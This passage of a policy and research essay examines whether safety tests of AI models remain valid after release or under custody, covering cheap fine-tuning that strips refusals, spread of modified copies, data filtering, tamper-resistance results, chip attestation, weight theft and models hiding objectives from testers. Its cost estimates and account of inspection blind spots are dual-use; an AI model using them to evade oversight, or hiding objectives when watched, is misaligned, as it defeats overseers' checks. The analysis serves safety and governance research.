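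Removing the first modified copy does little if others have already repackaged it. Suppose that a platform finds and removes each copy with probability *d*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* copies survives is

1 − *d*^*n*.

If the platform catches half of all modified copies, a single copy has a 50% chance of surviving. With three copies, roughly the average number for an original and its repackaged versions, the chance that at least one survives is 87.5%, and with ten it is 99.9%. Even if the platform catches 90% of copies, at least one of the ten survives about 65% of the time.

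The copies are not really independent, however. Three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies that 10a Labs found, and 20 accounts served 85.8% of the downloads that Sokhansanj tracked. Acting against a few accounts would therefore disrupt much of the supply, at least until others took over. A platform can also find modified models the way users do, by searching for the words that advertise them. A publisher who gives a copy an innocent name to keep it online makes it harder for casual users to find.

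Platforms do not seem to have acted on this scale in 2026. The listing that NPR counted was still public in May. GitHub told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks or malware campaigns, but not code that someone could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value. One of the three largest repackagers disappeared from Hugging Face with all its models some time after 10a Labs finished collecting data in March, but it isn't clear whether the platform or the account's owner removed them. 10a Labs says copies persist elsewhere but doesn't count them. The removal tool's developer told NPR that he was working to keep it available if platforms took such models down.

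A platform that did act would also hinder legitimate users. A researcher told NPR that law enforcement may want a modified model to simulate a terrorist attack. Security testers have similar needs.

### What US lawmakers have proposed

In late April 2026, a research centre supported by the Department of Homeland Security organised a demonstration of modified models for members of the US House of Representatives. One of them, Andy Ogles, said afterwards that such software was available on "kind of the black market". The sites are not black markets, as WYSU (2026) pointed out in its version of the NPR story, and people publish these models openly. According to Gizmodo, no federal rule requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models.

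The measures that followed mostly concern the companies that build models. In early June President Trump signed an order asking leading developers to submit their most capable models voluntarily for government cybersecurity tests before release. CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules* reports that two House members published a draft that week that would stop states from requiring tests before release but still let them regulate how people use AI. A company that modifies somebody else's model and sells access to it arguably both builds and uses AI, so it is uncertain which rule would apply to it. In August the administration introduced a framework for voluntary checks on new models, but Gizmodo reports that it exempted all open-source models.

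After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, House members proposed a stronger measure, a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Leading AI companies would have to build a shutdown switch, which the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use, according to Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*. Such a switch can stop a model on a company's own servers but not a copy on a private computer, and a modifier could presumably remove any switch the developer had built into published software.

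In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Blocking a model before its weights are released would also prevent modified copies. Blocking it after release might stop the company from selling access, but the copies would remain. All of these measures were proposals or voluntary arrangements, and none was aimed mainly at people who publish modified versions of models already released.

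### What remains of the barrier

The graded-cost view needs a modest correction here. Commey's model assumes that default safeguards deter a share δ of opportunists' misuse. Let δ₀ be that share in a world without modified copies. Now suppose that a fraction *q* of the deterred people go looking for a modified copy, and that a fraction *s* of those who look end up with one that they can run and that suits their purpose. The share still deterred is

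δ = δ₀ (1 − *qs*).

The next table shows how much of the original deterrence survives. Its values are only illustrations, because nobody has measured *q* or *s*.

| Share of deterred people who look for a modified copy | Small model, where 90% of them succeed | Very large model, where 20% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 98% |
| 50% | 55% | 90% |
| 90% | 19% | 82% |

The financial barrier has practically gone for small models, because modified copies are plentiful, free and able to run on an ordinary computer. So *s* must be high, and the only remaining protection is that some people don't know about the copies or can't be bothered to look for them. Judging by the downloads, that may still be a large group. It probably includes most people who would misuse a model on impulse, but few who would plan it.

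More of the barrier remains for very large models. One person can remove the refusals for everyone, but each private user still has to own or rent expensive machines. Hosted services are now removing that obstacle. If they became common and served anyone without checks, *s* for large models would come close to its value for small ones. Companies and governments can still influence whether this happens, since a hosted service, unlike a downloaded file, has an operator.

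Small models also catch up over time with larger, older ones, as Volkov's comparison showed, so an ability that needs a rack of machines this year may later fit on one graphics card. Someone would then only have to modify the small model to make the ability usable on that card, even if the modified copy of the large model spread no further.

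## Whether the verified property was a refusal or a missing capability

People can remove a model's refusals without teaching it anything. If the model never learned a subject, they have to teach it that subject before they have a useful modified version to share. If that takes a lot of resources, a test that found a capability missing could stay reliable long after a refusal score is no longer useful.

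Fine-tuning removes refusals quickly because refusal training changes the model so little. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers, who describe fine-tuning as usually adding a thin "wrapper" around capabilities that stay much as they were. They add that a little more fine-tuning revives those capabilities. A modifier therefore needs only a few examples of a model answering the kind of request it was trained to refuse. According to Tse and colleagues, the model can generate these examples itself with its safety training still in place, so the modifier does not have to collect them.

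Missing knowledge has to come from outside the model. Tse and colleagues write that a capability the model never learned "cannot be reactivated" by a later user. The model could still learn it for the first time, so how long the test result holds depends on how much data, time and money that takes.

### One low score, several possible causes

A low score on a dangerous subject does not show whether the model has the knowledge but refuses to use it, went through unlearning, or was never trained on the subject.

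Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, explain why these cases can look alike at release and differ afterwards. Let *s(w)* be the score of the released weights *w* on the forbidden subject, and let *w′* be the weights after one small step of hostile training. Then, approximately,

*s(w′)* − *s(w)* ≤ *ηK*‖*g*‖.

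Here *η* is the size of the step, *K* is how sharply the score can respond to a change in the weights, and ‖*g*‖ is the size of the part of the update that affects the forbidden subject. A test before release measures *s(w)* and provides no information about *g*. Li and colleagues give an example of two models that answer identically but whose scores would rise at different speeds. Most unlearning methods lower *s(w)* without limiting *g*.

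They also tried this on a model with about two billion parameters. They left facts about 20 invented authors out of its training, then applied four existing unlearning methods as a precaution. Next they taught it eight facts about each author and measured how much of this material someone could extract. The score rose from 0.112 to 0.326 with one method and from 0.032 to 0.257 with another. The scores before teaching differed widely, but the model learned a substantial amount in every case.

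The experiment is also a warning against relying on missing knowledge, because this model had never seen the facts and learned many of them from 160 examples. A weapons-related field of science is much larger than a few facts about a person, and O'Brien and colleagues tested whether that makes it harder to add.

### Training a model without the subject

The UK AI Security Institute's claim that filtering training data can be over ten times more effective than later safeguards comes from *Deep Ignorance*, a study it worked on with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. The team removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained new models on the rest.

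The filter has two stages. First, the team used a language model to draw up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the training data without further checks. A small classifier then judged the rest and returned the harmless ones. The whole process took about a day and a half on 80 chips, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

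The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. In the main part of pretraining they used the keyword list alone and discarded 8.42% of the documents. For the final stretch they tried two versions, discarding 9.36% with the list alone and 4.96% with the list and the classifier together. Many of the discarded documents must have been harmless biology.

Deep Ignorance trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, including one on unfiltered data for comparison. It measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on harmless science that is close to what a weapon-maker would need. The test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest of the four options gives 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, and training had only brought the unfiltered model to 50%. The researchers dropped the questions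 that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a version that scores each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives.

They compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the strongest safeguards that developers can add after pretraining. Circuit breaking scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material and is meant to leave the rest intact.

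| Test | Models trained on filtered data | Unfiltered models with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge at release, multiple choice | Less than the unfiltered model | Slightly less still |
| Knowledge at release, answers scored separately | At the level of chance | Slightly more |
| General ability | No visible loss outside biology | Similarly small effect |
| Hostile fine-tuning, up to 10,000 steps | Resisted | Gave way after less than a tenth as much |
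| Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text | Dangerous knowledge did not increase | Safeguard soon stopped working |
| Questions with the answer in an attached document | Answered well | Mostly failed to answer |
| Hostile fine-tuning and an attached document together | Answered well | Answered well |

The heaviest tampering used 305 million tokens of text on the forbidden subject, taken from the same collection that had supplied the key terms. This was more fine-tuning than any comparable study published by then had tried on models of at least a billion parameters. The filtered models did worse on one test, in which the researchers manipulated the model's internal signals while it answered multiple-choice questions. The manipulation failed when they scored each answer separately, so they suspect that it improved the model's guessing.

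The row on encyclopedia text matters for the many companies that adapt a model without bad intentions. They could undo circuit breaking without noticing, whereas a filtered model still lacks knowledge of the missing subject unless the new data covers it.

The models were small, however, and much weaker than the leading ones of the time. They worked only with text and had not been through the usual training to follow instructions. Multiple-choice questions about harmless science are also weak evidence of whether someone could carry out an attack. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone might find a stronger attack than theirs.

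The team also tried teaching models false information. They had a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rewrite the collection with errors and mixed the results into the last part of training. This did not improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

### When the user supplies the document

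A filtered model can still answer a question about a subject it lacks knowledge of if the prompt supplies the information. Researchers tested this with 1,000 questions drawn from the abstracts of biology papers, asking each one with and without the abstract. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstract this way, so it complements filtering, and models with both safeguards also withstood some other attacks better. But combining fine-tuning with an attached document defeated the safeguards of every model they tested.

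O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who has found the right document could read it themselves, in which case the model adds little. Casper and colleagues are less sure. They expect models with knowledge of a field to search for technical answers better than models without it, just as human experts search better than novices. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this directly on large models. If they are right, filtering still gives some protection when a model has web access, because the model has to find and understand the document first.

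This limits what a tester can claim. The claim that a model does not contain the knowledge may stay true for a long time after release. But the claim that it cannot help with the task was not true of the filtered models even on the day the team finished them, because their ability to help depends on what the user attaches.

### Where filtering has achieved less

By contrast, Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues found one way of filtering ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues infer that filtering can work, but that its success may depend on how developers do it. Comparisons are difficult because developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computation they used to remove it.

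The two studies also differ in ways that could explain the result. The larger gpt-oss model has about 120 billion parameters, roughly 17 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. It is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters. OpenAI also trained its model to use a web browser for the biology tests, so the model could look up information it lacked. This resembles the combination of fine-tuning and documents that got past every safeguard in *Deep Ignorance*. Neither explanation is established, and testing filters of different strictness on a large model would help distinguish them.

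Filtering training data cannot be expected to make a refusal permanent. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models sometimes became easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues attacked one family of such models themselves and found no consistent improvement in resistance to fine-tuning. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply, which require no special facts.

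Casper and colleagues add that filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science or engineering than for narrow topics within them. This may be because a model that understands the surrounding field well needs only a few more facts to learn a narrow topic within it. The 160 facts in the experiment by Li and colleagues fit this explanation, though they were about people rather than science.

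Hacking may be especially hard to filter out, because offensive skills overlap so much with ordinary programming and with defence. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a test at release may show that the model is poor at hacking. But if it is still a good programmer, it might need much less teaching to learn hacking than a model that has never seen any relevant biology would need to learn that biology.

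### Safeguards added after pretraining

Filtering means training a model from scratch, so it doesn't help a developer that already has one. Many researchers have therefore looked for ways to make a finished model resistant to later fine-tuning. Some simulate hostile fine-tuning during training and teach the model to withstand it, and others try to remove dangerous knowledge.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, an influential early method for making safeguards resist tampering. The paper applied TAR to both weapons-related knowledge and refusals, described it as the first method to remain robust under the attacks tested, and concluded that progress on tamper resistance was tractable.

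In December 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues published a study of how developers test such claims. O'Brien and colleagues report that this study and a later one found TAR poor at resisting fine-tuning and liable to damage a model's fluency and unrelated abilities, which is partly why they left TAR out of their own comparison. Tse and colleagues draw a broader lesson from Qi's study, that the usual tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are.

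Casper and colleagues write that developers often report that a model resists thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples, but the best result when other researchers run the tests is only several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to seriously damage the model's general abilities.

Part of this gap may arise because some claims count training steps and others count examples. A step usually processes several examples. O'Brien and colleagues used 16 per step, and at that rate 10,000 examples would make only 625 steps. But 50,000 examples would make more than 3,000 steps, which is well beyond what outsiders have confirmed. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know how many examples each step contains, how long they are, and who chose the attack.

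Unlearning has worked no better. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that common methods hide dangerous knowledge without removing it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods. They add that even after successful unlearning, a model that is good at using information in its prompt can regain the knowledge that way.

Li and colleagues propose a newer method that tries to block the routes through which a model would learn the forbidden subject, in effect making *g* small as well as *s(w)*. In a preliminary experiment, slowing the parts of the model that seemed most important for this learning reduced the gain by up to about 24%. The full method goes further, and they report that it resists later teaching better than earlier methods on two benchmarks and several families of models. But these are the developers' own tests, and the history of TAR is a good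 reason to wait for independent ones.

### Twenty-one models under the same attacks

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering, to make tests of tamper resistance comparable. Seven kinds were hostile, and two were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data. Most of the models had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and five were versions of Llama 3 with special defences.

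For each pairing of model and attack, the team ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result. They scored answers to dangerous requests from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They rejected any attack that lowered the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by more than a tenth. This limit matters because careless training can produce a model that agrees to everything and is useless. When the team ignored the limit, one model's score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%.

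Every model ended with a worst-case score above 0.74. The ordinary models with seven or eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores, but by less.

TAR reduced the worst-case score of one Llama model by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 18% on the general test before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended one. Part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' general test scores to between 7% and 9%, and the attacks still got harmful answers from those models. Four of the others changed the average score for harmful answers by at most 0.04 on two of the three models.

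Defences did better against a weaker attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. With carefully chosen settings, one defence lowered the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, and from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. Against the full-strength attack, the same defences left scores of 0.82 or more. Such defences could help against accidental damage, or on a hosted service that screens its customers' training data, but they offer little protection for downloaded weights, because whoever does the training chooses the data.

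The benchmark's main results concern fairly small models, although early trials on models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters gave similar scores. Hossain and colleagues tested only whether models refuse and did not examine models that lack the knowledge, so their results don't contradict *Deep Ignorance*. The results do show that a good refusal score, even for a model with special defences, is very weak evidence about what people can get from the weights.

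### From steps to hours and dollars

Steps are a convenient unit for researchers but not for someone deciding whether a safeguard will deter anyone. O'Brien and colleagues give enough detail for a rough conversion. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which is 34 GPU-hours. If that was the time for one run of 10,000 steps, each step took

17 × 3,600 / 10,000 ≈ 6 seconds.

If it covered several runs, the steps were faster and the costs below are too high. The table uses a rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, which is a guess at a typical rate.

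| Amount of hostile fine-tuning | Time on two chips | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps, enough to undo many safeguards | 5 minutes | $0.50 |
| 500 steps, about the best that outsiders have confirmed for later safeguards | 51 minutes | $5 |
| 10,000 steps, the most tried on the filtered models | 17 hours | $102 |
| 100,000 steps, ten times more | 7 days | $1,020 |

Casper and colleagues say that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The cost agrees with the table, where 3,000 steps come to about $31. At the table's rate, those steps would take about five hours, so finishing in minutes would require more chips or smaller steps. The difference in steps between a weak and a strong safeguard can cost only a few dollars.

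The computation for each token grows roughly with the number of parameters, so 10,000 steps would cost about $1,000 on a model with 70 billion parameters and about $15,000 on one with a trillion. Some large models would cost less because they use only part of their weights for each token. A professional team could easily pay these amounts, but many casual users could not.

The heaviest attack on the filtered models used 305 million tokens, only about 0.06% of the 550 billion they were originally trained on. Under the European Commission's criterion of one third, a modifier could do about 600 times as much training before becoming a provider.

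O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that 10,000 steps is a lot in absolute terms. They write that anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. So if filtering deters people, the computing bill probably isn't the reason.

### Whether training data is the real obstacle

The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on a collection of 24,453 documents that specialists had selected for research. The collection's makers reported spending over $200,000 on the datasets and tests together. From this, O'Brien and colleagues infer that good data for hostile fine-tuning might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help. Dangerous material could be harder to assemble than their harmless substitute. They also say nobody understands well how the effort put into such data affects the result.

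If this is right, the cost of restoring a missing capability is roughly

*C* = *Gp* + *D*,

where *G* is the number of GPU-hours, *p* the price of each and *D* the cost of the data. Suppose that *D* is $50,000, a guess within the range that O'Brien and colleagues suggest, and take their 34 GPU-hours at $3 each. The total is $50,102. If computing becomes three times cheaper every year, the total after three years is still about $50,004. The cost of undoing a refusal, by contrast, is nearly all computing and expert time.

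How long a capability stays missing therefore depends much more on the price of data than on the price of chips. The price of data may not fall smoothly, because if somebody publishes a suitable dataset, *D* drops to almost nothing for everyone at once. A published dataset could be used on every model whose developer filtered out the same subject, whereas a modified copy of one model helps only people who want that model. To guard against this, O'Brien and colleagues did not release the documents that their filter had removed.

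Stronger models could also lower *D*. They already have for refusals, since a model can generate the examples that undo its own refusal training. This method doesn't work for missing knowledge, because a model that lacks the knowledge cannot write accurate training material about it. The material has to come from another source, such as scientific papers or a different model.

AI systems are useful for part of this work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote O'Brien and colleagues' 1,000 exam questions, and OpenAI's o3 prepared some of the training material for the tests on gpt-oss. But Claude wrote the exam questions from a collection that specialists had already chosen, and reformatting good material is easier than finding it or knowing whether it is right. A person without expertise might not notice plausible errors in AI-written material, and a model trained on a dataset full of them would learn the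 wrong things.

If an open-weight model already contains the knowledge, an attacker could remove its refusals and use it directly. Transferring its knowledge to a filtered model makes sense only if the filtered model is much better at something else, such as planning or laboratory problem-solving. This may happen more often as open-weight models become more capable, since a new filtered model could be far stronger than an old unfiltered one. An attacker could also transfer the knowledge from a hosted model, unless its provider caught the attempt.

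Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much the need for data would hold people back. In the experiments so far, one large, carefully chosen collection was not enough to restore the capability in small models, which is more encouraging than the price of the data alone would suggest. The experiments don't show how much data would have been enough, or whether data written by a 2026 model would work better.

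### What becomes of each result

The verdicts below concern copies that other people may have changed, and assume that the developer has published the weights.

| What the testers verified | After release | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses harmful requests | Lapses | A few dozen examples and a few minutes can undo it |
| The model refuses even after fine-tuning, thanks to a special defence | Lapses for deliberate tampering, but may hold for small or accidental changes | Strong attacks succeeded on every model that Hossain and colleagues tested |
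| Unlearning has removed a dangerous subject | Lapses in most cases, or weakens quickly | The knowledge often remains, and outsiders have restored it within several hundred steps |
| The training data left out a whole field, and the model lacks the knowledge | Largely holds within the tested budget, then weakens as data and methods improve | Small filtered models resisted 10,000 steps |
| The model cannot help even when the user supplies documents | Filtering does not establish this, before or after release | Filtered models answered well with the text in front of them |

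The fourth verdict is the least secure. It depends heavily on one study, which covered only small models and one subject, and the gpt-oss result shows that filtering the training data can achieve little. A tester who sees a low score should therefore ask for the tampering results as well as a description of the filter. If hostile training on the missing subject quickly raises the score, the capability was hidden or easy to learn, whatever the developer removed from the data.

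Once the weights are public, outsiders can check a claim that the model lacks a capability by trying to teach the original model the missing subject and reporting how far they got. Each serious attempt that fails makes the claim more credible, and a single success would disprove it at that budget. Outsiders cannot, however, count the copies whose refusals someone has removed.

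## Whether custody is enough for lasting assurance

A developer that keeps the weights to itself runs every copy and so can count them. On the lapse view, this control is the only thing an inspector can usefully verify. But even if release ends assurance about refusals, that assurance may end earlier, while the developer still has custody. The developer may change the model after the test or let customers change it, and a thief may copy the weights without anyone noticing.

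### Proving which model is running

An inspector who checks a file's digest learns that the file is the tested one, but not that the machines answering customers have loaded it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a way to find out. It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a chip that runs only approved code and whose contents the machine's operator should not be able to read. The procedure has four steps:

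1. During the test, the chip computes a digest of the weights and of the software that runs them.
2. It signs the digest with a private key stored inside the chip.
3. When the model later serves customers, the chip computes and signs a digest again.
4. The inspector compares the two signed digests without seeing the weights.

If they match, customers are using the model that the testers examined. Scher and Thiergart consider the problem nearly solved in theory for simple tests, but in 2024 they estimated that a working system was one to four years away. At that time, Nvidia's version worked only when the whole model ran on a single chip, and large models need many chips. The UK AI Security Institute has since used such features in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, in which it ran safety tests while keeping each side's material confidential.

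The comparison is only as trustworthy as the chip. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, call the record of security features in chips mixed at best. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw once the chip is made, and replacing four million leading AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

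A signed digest also covers only the moment of signing. The company in the earlier example, which swapped its model as soon as the inspectors left, could also swap it after signing. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that chips sign a certificate for every job they run. *Secure boot*, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, would prevent the operator from skipping or deleting certificates. Inspectors who came every 90 days could then check what had run since their last visit, and it would no longer matter that someone can remove refusals in ten minutes. But the certificates would cover only the machines that produce them, so the inspectors would still need to know that no copy was running elsewhere.

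### Checking a service from outside

Most customers have no signed certificate and can judge a service only by its answers. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *CertClaim* for coding agents, which are programs that use an AI model to write and run code. A provider may legitimately add instructions or switch off the model's longer reasoning without changing the model. Lu and colleagues tested six existing auditing methods on honest services running Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model. Every method wrongly flagged the provider under at least one permitted setting, and three rejected every service that had reasoning switched off.

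Making the audit more tolerant did not help. On a standardised scale, three permitted settings moved the agent's behaviour by 4.6 to 13.5 units, while three altered copies of the model, one of which had lost its refusal behaviour, moved it by only 1.7 to 3.1. A tolerance wide enough to accept all three permitted settings therefore also accepted all three altered copies.

Lu and colleagues' own method compares the service with each permitted setting separately. It accepts the provider's claim only if a single setting explains all the evidence, including the agent's behaviour on coding tasks and its answers to separate questions. In their experiments, it kept false accusations within the 5% limit in all 18 combinations of model, software and tasks, and it detected all three altered copies. These are the developers' own results. The method also requires the auditor to have a full list of the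 permitted settings.

The auditor also needs a trusted reference to compare against. For an open-weight model, this is the published weights. For a closed model, it is the developer's own service, so the audit can show that a reseller supplies the same model as the developer, but not that this is the model that was tested.

### What verification proposals for international agreements cover

The most detailed plans for verifying custody and use come from research on international agreements. Baker and colleagues consider a state or company that must prove to a suspicious rival that it is following agreed rules on AI. Inspectors would have to check that declared work took place and complied with the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that there were no hidden data centres. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of evidence, and the last column below gives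 its assessment of whether each could also cover small-scale use of a leading model.

| Layer | What it provides | Could it cover small-scale use? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what the chips ran | Possibly |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | Possibly |
| Analog sensors | Readings such as power use, to compare with the declared work | Unlikely, because small jobs disappear in the margin of error |
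| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Unlikely, because few people need to be involved |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff tell inspectors | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| National intelligence | Information from spying and intercepted communications | Unlikely, for the same reason |

Baker and colleagues designed all this for activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Two thousand chips running for 60 days provide

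2,000 × 60 × 24 = 2,880,000 chip-hours.

If inspectors could account for all but 1% of 2.88 million chip-hours, 28,800 would remain unexplained. The heaviest attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* took 34 GPU-hours, so that would be enough to repeat it about 850 times. An inspection regime could therefore succeed at its own task and still miss every removal of safeguards in the data centres it monitored.

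The threshold is deliberately high. A hundred high-end gaming cards have about as much computing power as 33 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so a rule that covered tens of AI chips would require inspectors to track gaming hardware. Baker and colleagues see the limit partly as a protection against government overreach, but they concede that a leading model may not need to run at large scale to be dangerous.

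They intend their methods for all models, from open-source ones to those that companies use only internally, and note that published weights would allow more direct testing. Such testing would help inspectors learn about the published model, but someone who modifies a copy at home is far below the threshold.

Scher and Thiergart organise their survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, around three goals for inspectors: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that a model's test results are authentic. Rules on how people use a model would be harder to verify, because inspectors would need to know where every copy is running. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising approach is to keep the weights in a few closely monitored data centres. They doubt that any authority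 could control all the necessary hardware if a model runs on consumer machines.

This supports part of the lapse view, since inspectors cannot account for every copy of a published model. But neither proposal guarantees that custody will work indefinitely. Baker and colleagues expect violations to become easier as chips improve and training becomes more efficient, and they think the main benefit of verification is that it can give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences. A state could keep perfect custody of one model and still face the same danger from another that someone else trained more cheaply.

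### A stolen copy leaves the original in place

Unlike publication, theft may end custody without the developer noticing. A thief copies the file and leaves the original in place, so the digest still matches and the developer's machines still produce valid certificates. No theft had been confirmed as of December 2025, but this is only mild reassurance because an unnoticed theft would not be on record.

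Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 RAND report by Nevo and colleagues on securing model weights, and call for heavy early investment in security. For an international agreement, the protection would also have to withstand insiders, including the government that runs the data centre. They estimate that it would take one to five years to develop a workable way to confine weights to one or a few data centres.

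One possible defence exploits the size of the file. A data centre that serves text needs to send out relatively little data. Suppose that it serves 100,000 customers at once, each of whom receives 50 tokens a second at about four bytes per token. The total is

100,000 × 50 × 4 = 20 million bytes a second.

A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per weight. If the data centre physically limits its outgoing traffic to what customers need, and a thief can divert 1% of it unnoticed, copying the file takes 29 days, which gives the operator time to discover the theft. At the same rate, copying a model with eight billion parameters, at four gigabytes, would take under six hours, so the defence works much better for large models.

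Confidence in custody itself declines with time. If the chance of a theft is *s* per year, the chance that custody is still intact after *t* years is

(1 − *s*)^*t*.

With an illustrative 1% yearly risk of an undetected loss of custody, the probability that custody still holds is 97% after three years and 90% after ten. Custody ends in a single event, but an inspector who cannot detect that event gradually becomes less sure that it has not happened.

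Theft does less damage than publication, at least at first. A government that steals a model to use it secretly has a reason not to share it, so the refusals the developer trained into the model continue to restrain everyone else. They do not restrain the thief, and only a missing capability or a worst-case test can still give assurance there.

### The holder can change the model, and the test can miss something

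Developers can invalidate a test without bad intentions by modifying the model afterward. Scher and Thiergart point out that such changes are common between outside testing and release, and they suggest a secure record of every change, which an inspector could use to confirm that the released model descends from the tested one with only a few modifications.

Such a record would be more useful for helping inspectors decide when to repeat the test than for enforcing a limit on the number or size of changes. A limit would not guarantee much about behaviour, because a few dozen training steps can be enough to make a model stop refusing harmful requests. Repeating the test is worthwhile under custody because the developer can correct a fault for all its customers or withdraw the model.

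Even a test of exactly the right model may not support the claim that people base on it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, are concerned with claims of absence, for example that a model has no hidden objective. If a model behaves well whenever testers are watching, its record is the same as that of a model with nothing to hide. Suppose that a proportion *p* of models have a hidden objective, that such models pass the test with probability *a*, and that the others pass with probability *b*. The chance that a model which passed has a hidden objective is

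*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If *p* is 5% and models with and without hidden objectives always pass, the chance of a hidden objective after a pass is still 5%. If the test caught 95% of the models with hidden objectives and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, a pass would lower that chance to about 0.3%.

Researchers have achieved roughly that quality by examining a model's internal workings. Seth and Sankarapu cite one method that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers in realistic scenarios while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. That method detected deception in individual answers, not hidden objectives, and Seth and Sankarapu consider such methods too immature to settle the matter alone. The methods also need access to the weights, which independent testers of closed models seldom get. Custody may preserve the model exactly as it was tested, including anything the testers missed.

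### Customers who retrain a hosted model

*The Open-Weight Paradox* most directly challenges the idea that custody protects a model's safeguards. Many companies that keep their weights let customers fine-tune a hosted copy, which can undo its safety training, as the ten-example experiment on OpenAI's service showed. The paper concludes that restricting publication closes one route to undoing safeguards but does not fix the underlying weakness.

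It also argues that restriction sends people to places where nobody can supervise them. It cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025, and a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This evidence is indirect, because it concerns people evading export controls and workplace rules. It does not show how many people would turn to unsupervised models if companies published fewer weights.

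The main reply is still that the provider can see the fine-tuning job, test the finished model before the customer uses it, and switch it off. But Tse and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning services can override safeguards, so the contrast with open weights is weaker in practice than in principle.

The difference is easier to see in the notation used earlier. After publication, a user may have any version in *T(w, B)*, the set of everything that someone could make within a budget *B*. With a hosted service, the customer can use only a version from a smaller set, *S*, which contains those that the provider allows. The refusal rate that the provider can guarantee is

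min *r(v)* over all *v* in *S*.

If the provider tests every customised model and rejects those that refuse less than 90% of harmful requests, the minimum refusal rate is about 90%, as far as its test can measure. If it tests none, *S* may include versions that refuse hardly any harmful requests, and the guarantee is no better than for an open-weight model. Screening only the training data is a weaker safeguard, because training on harmless data can also reduce refusals.

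*The Open-Weight Paradox* partly accepts this reply. It says that restrictions combined with monitored cloud services and subsidised access would keep more activity open to audit, although determined people would still go elsewhere. Its objection is therefore strongest against providers that keep their weights private but do not check what their customers make from them.

### Models that learn in use

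In the cases so far, the model has changed only when somebody decided to change it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers models that update their weights continuously as people use them. A chatbot that looks up notes about earlier conversations is different, because its weights stay the same. As of January 2026, leading models did not learn continuously at scale, but the commercial appeal is clear, because users want a model that remembers corrections and keeps up with new information.

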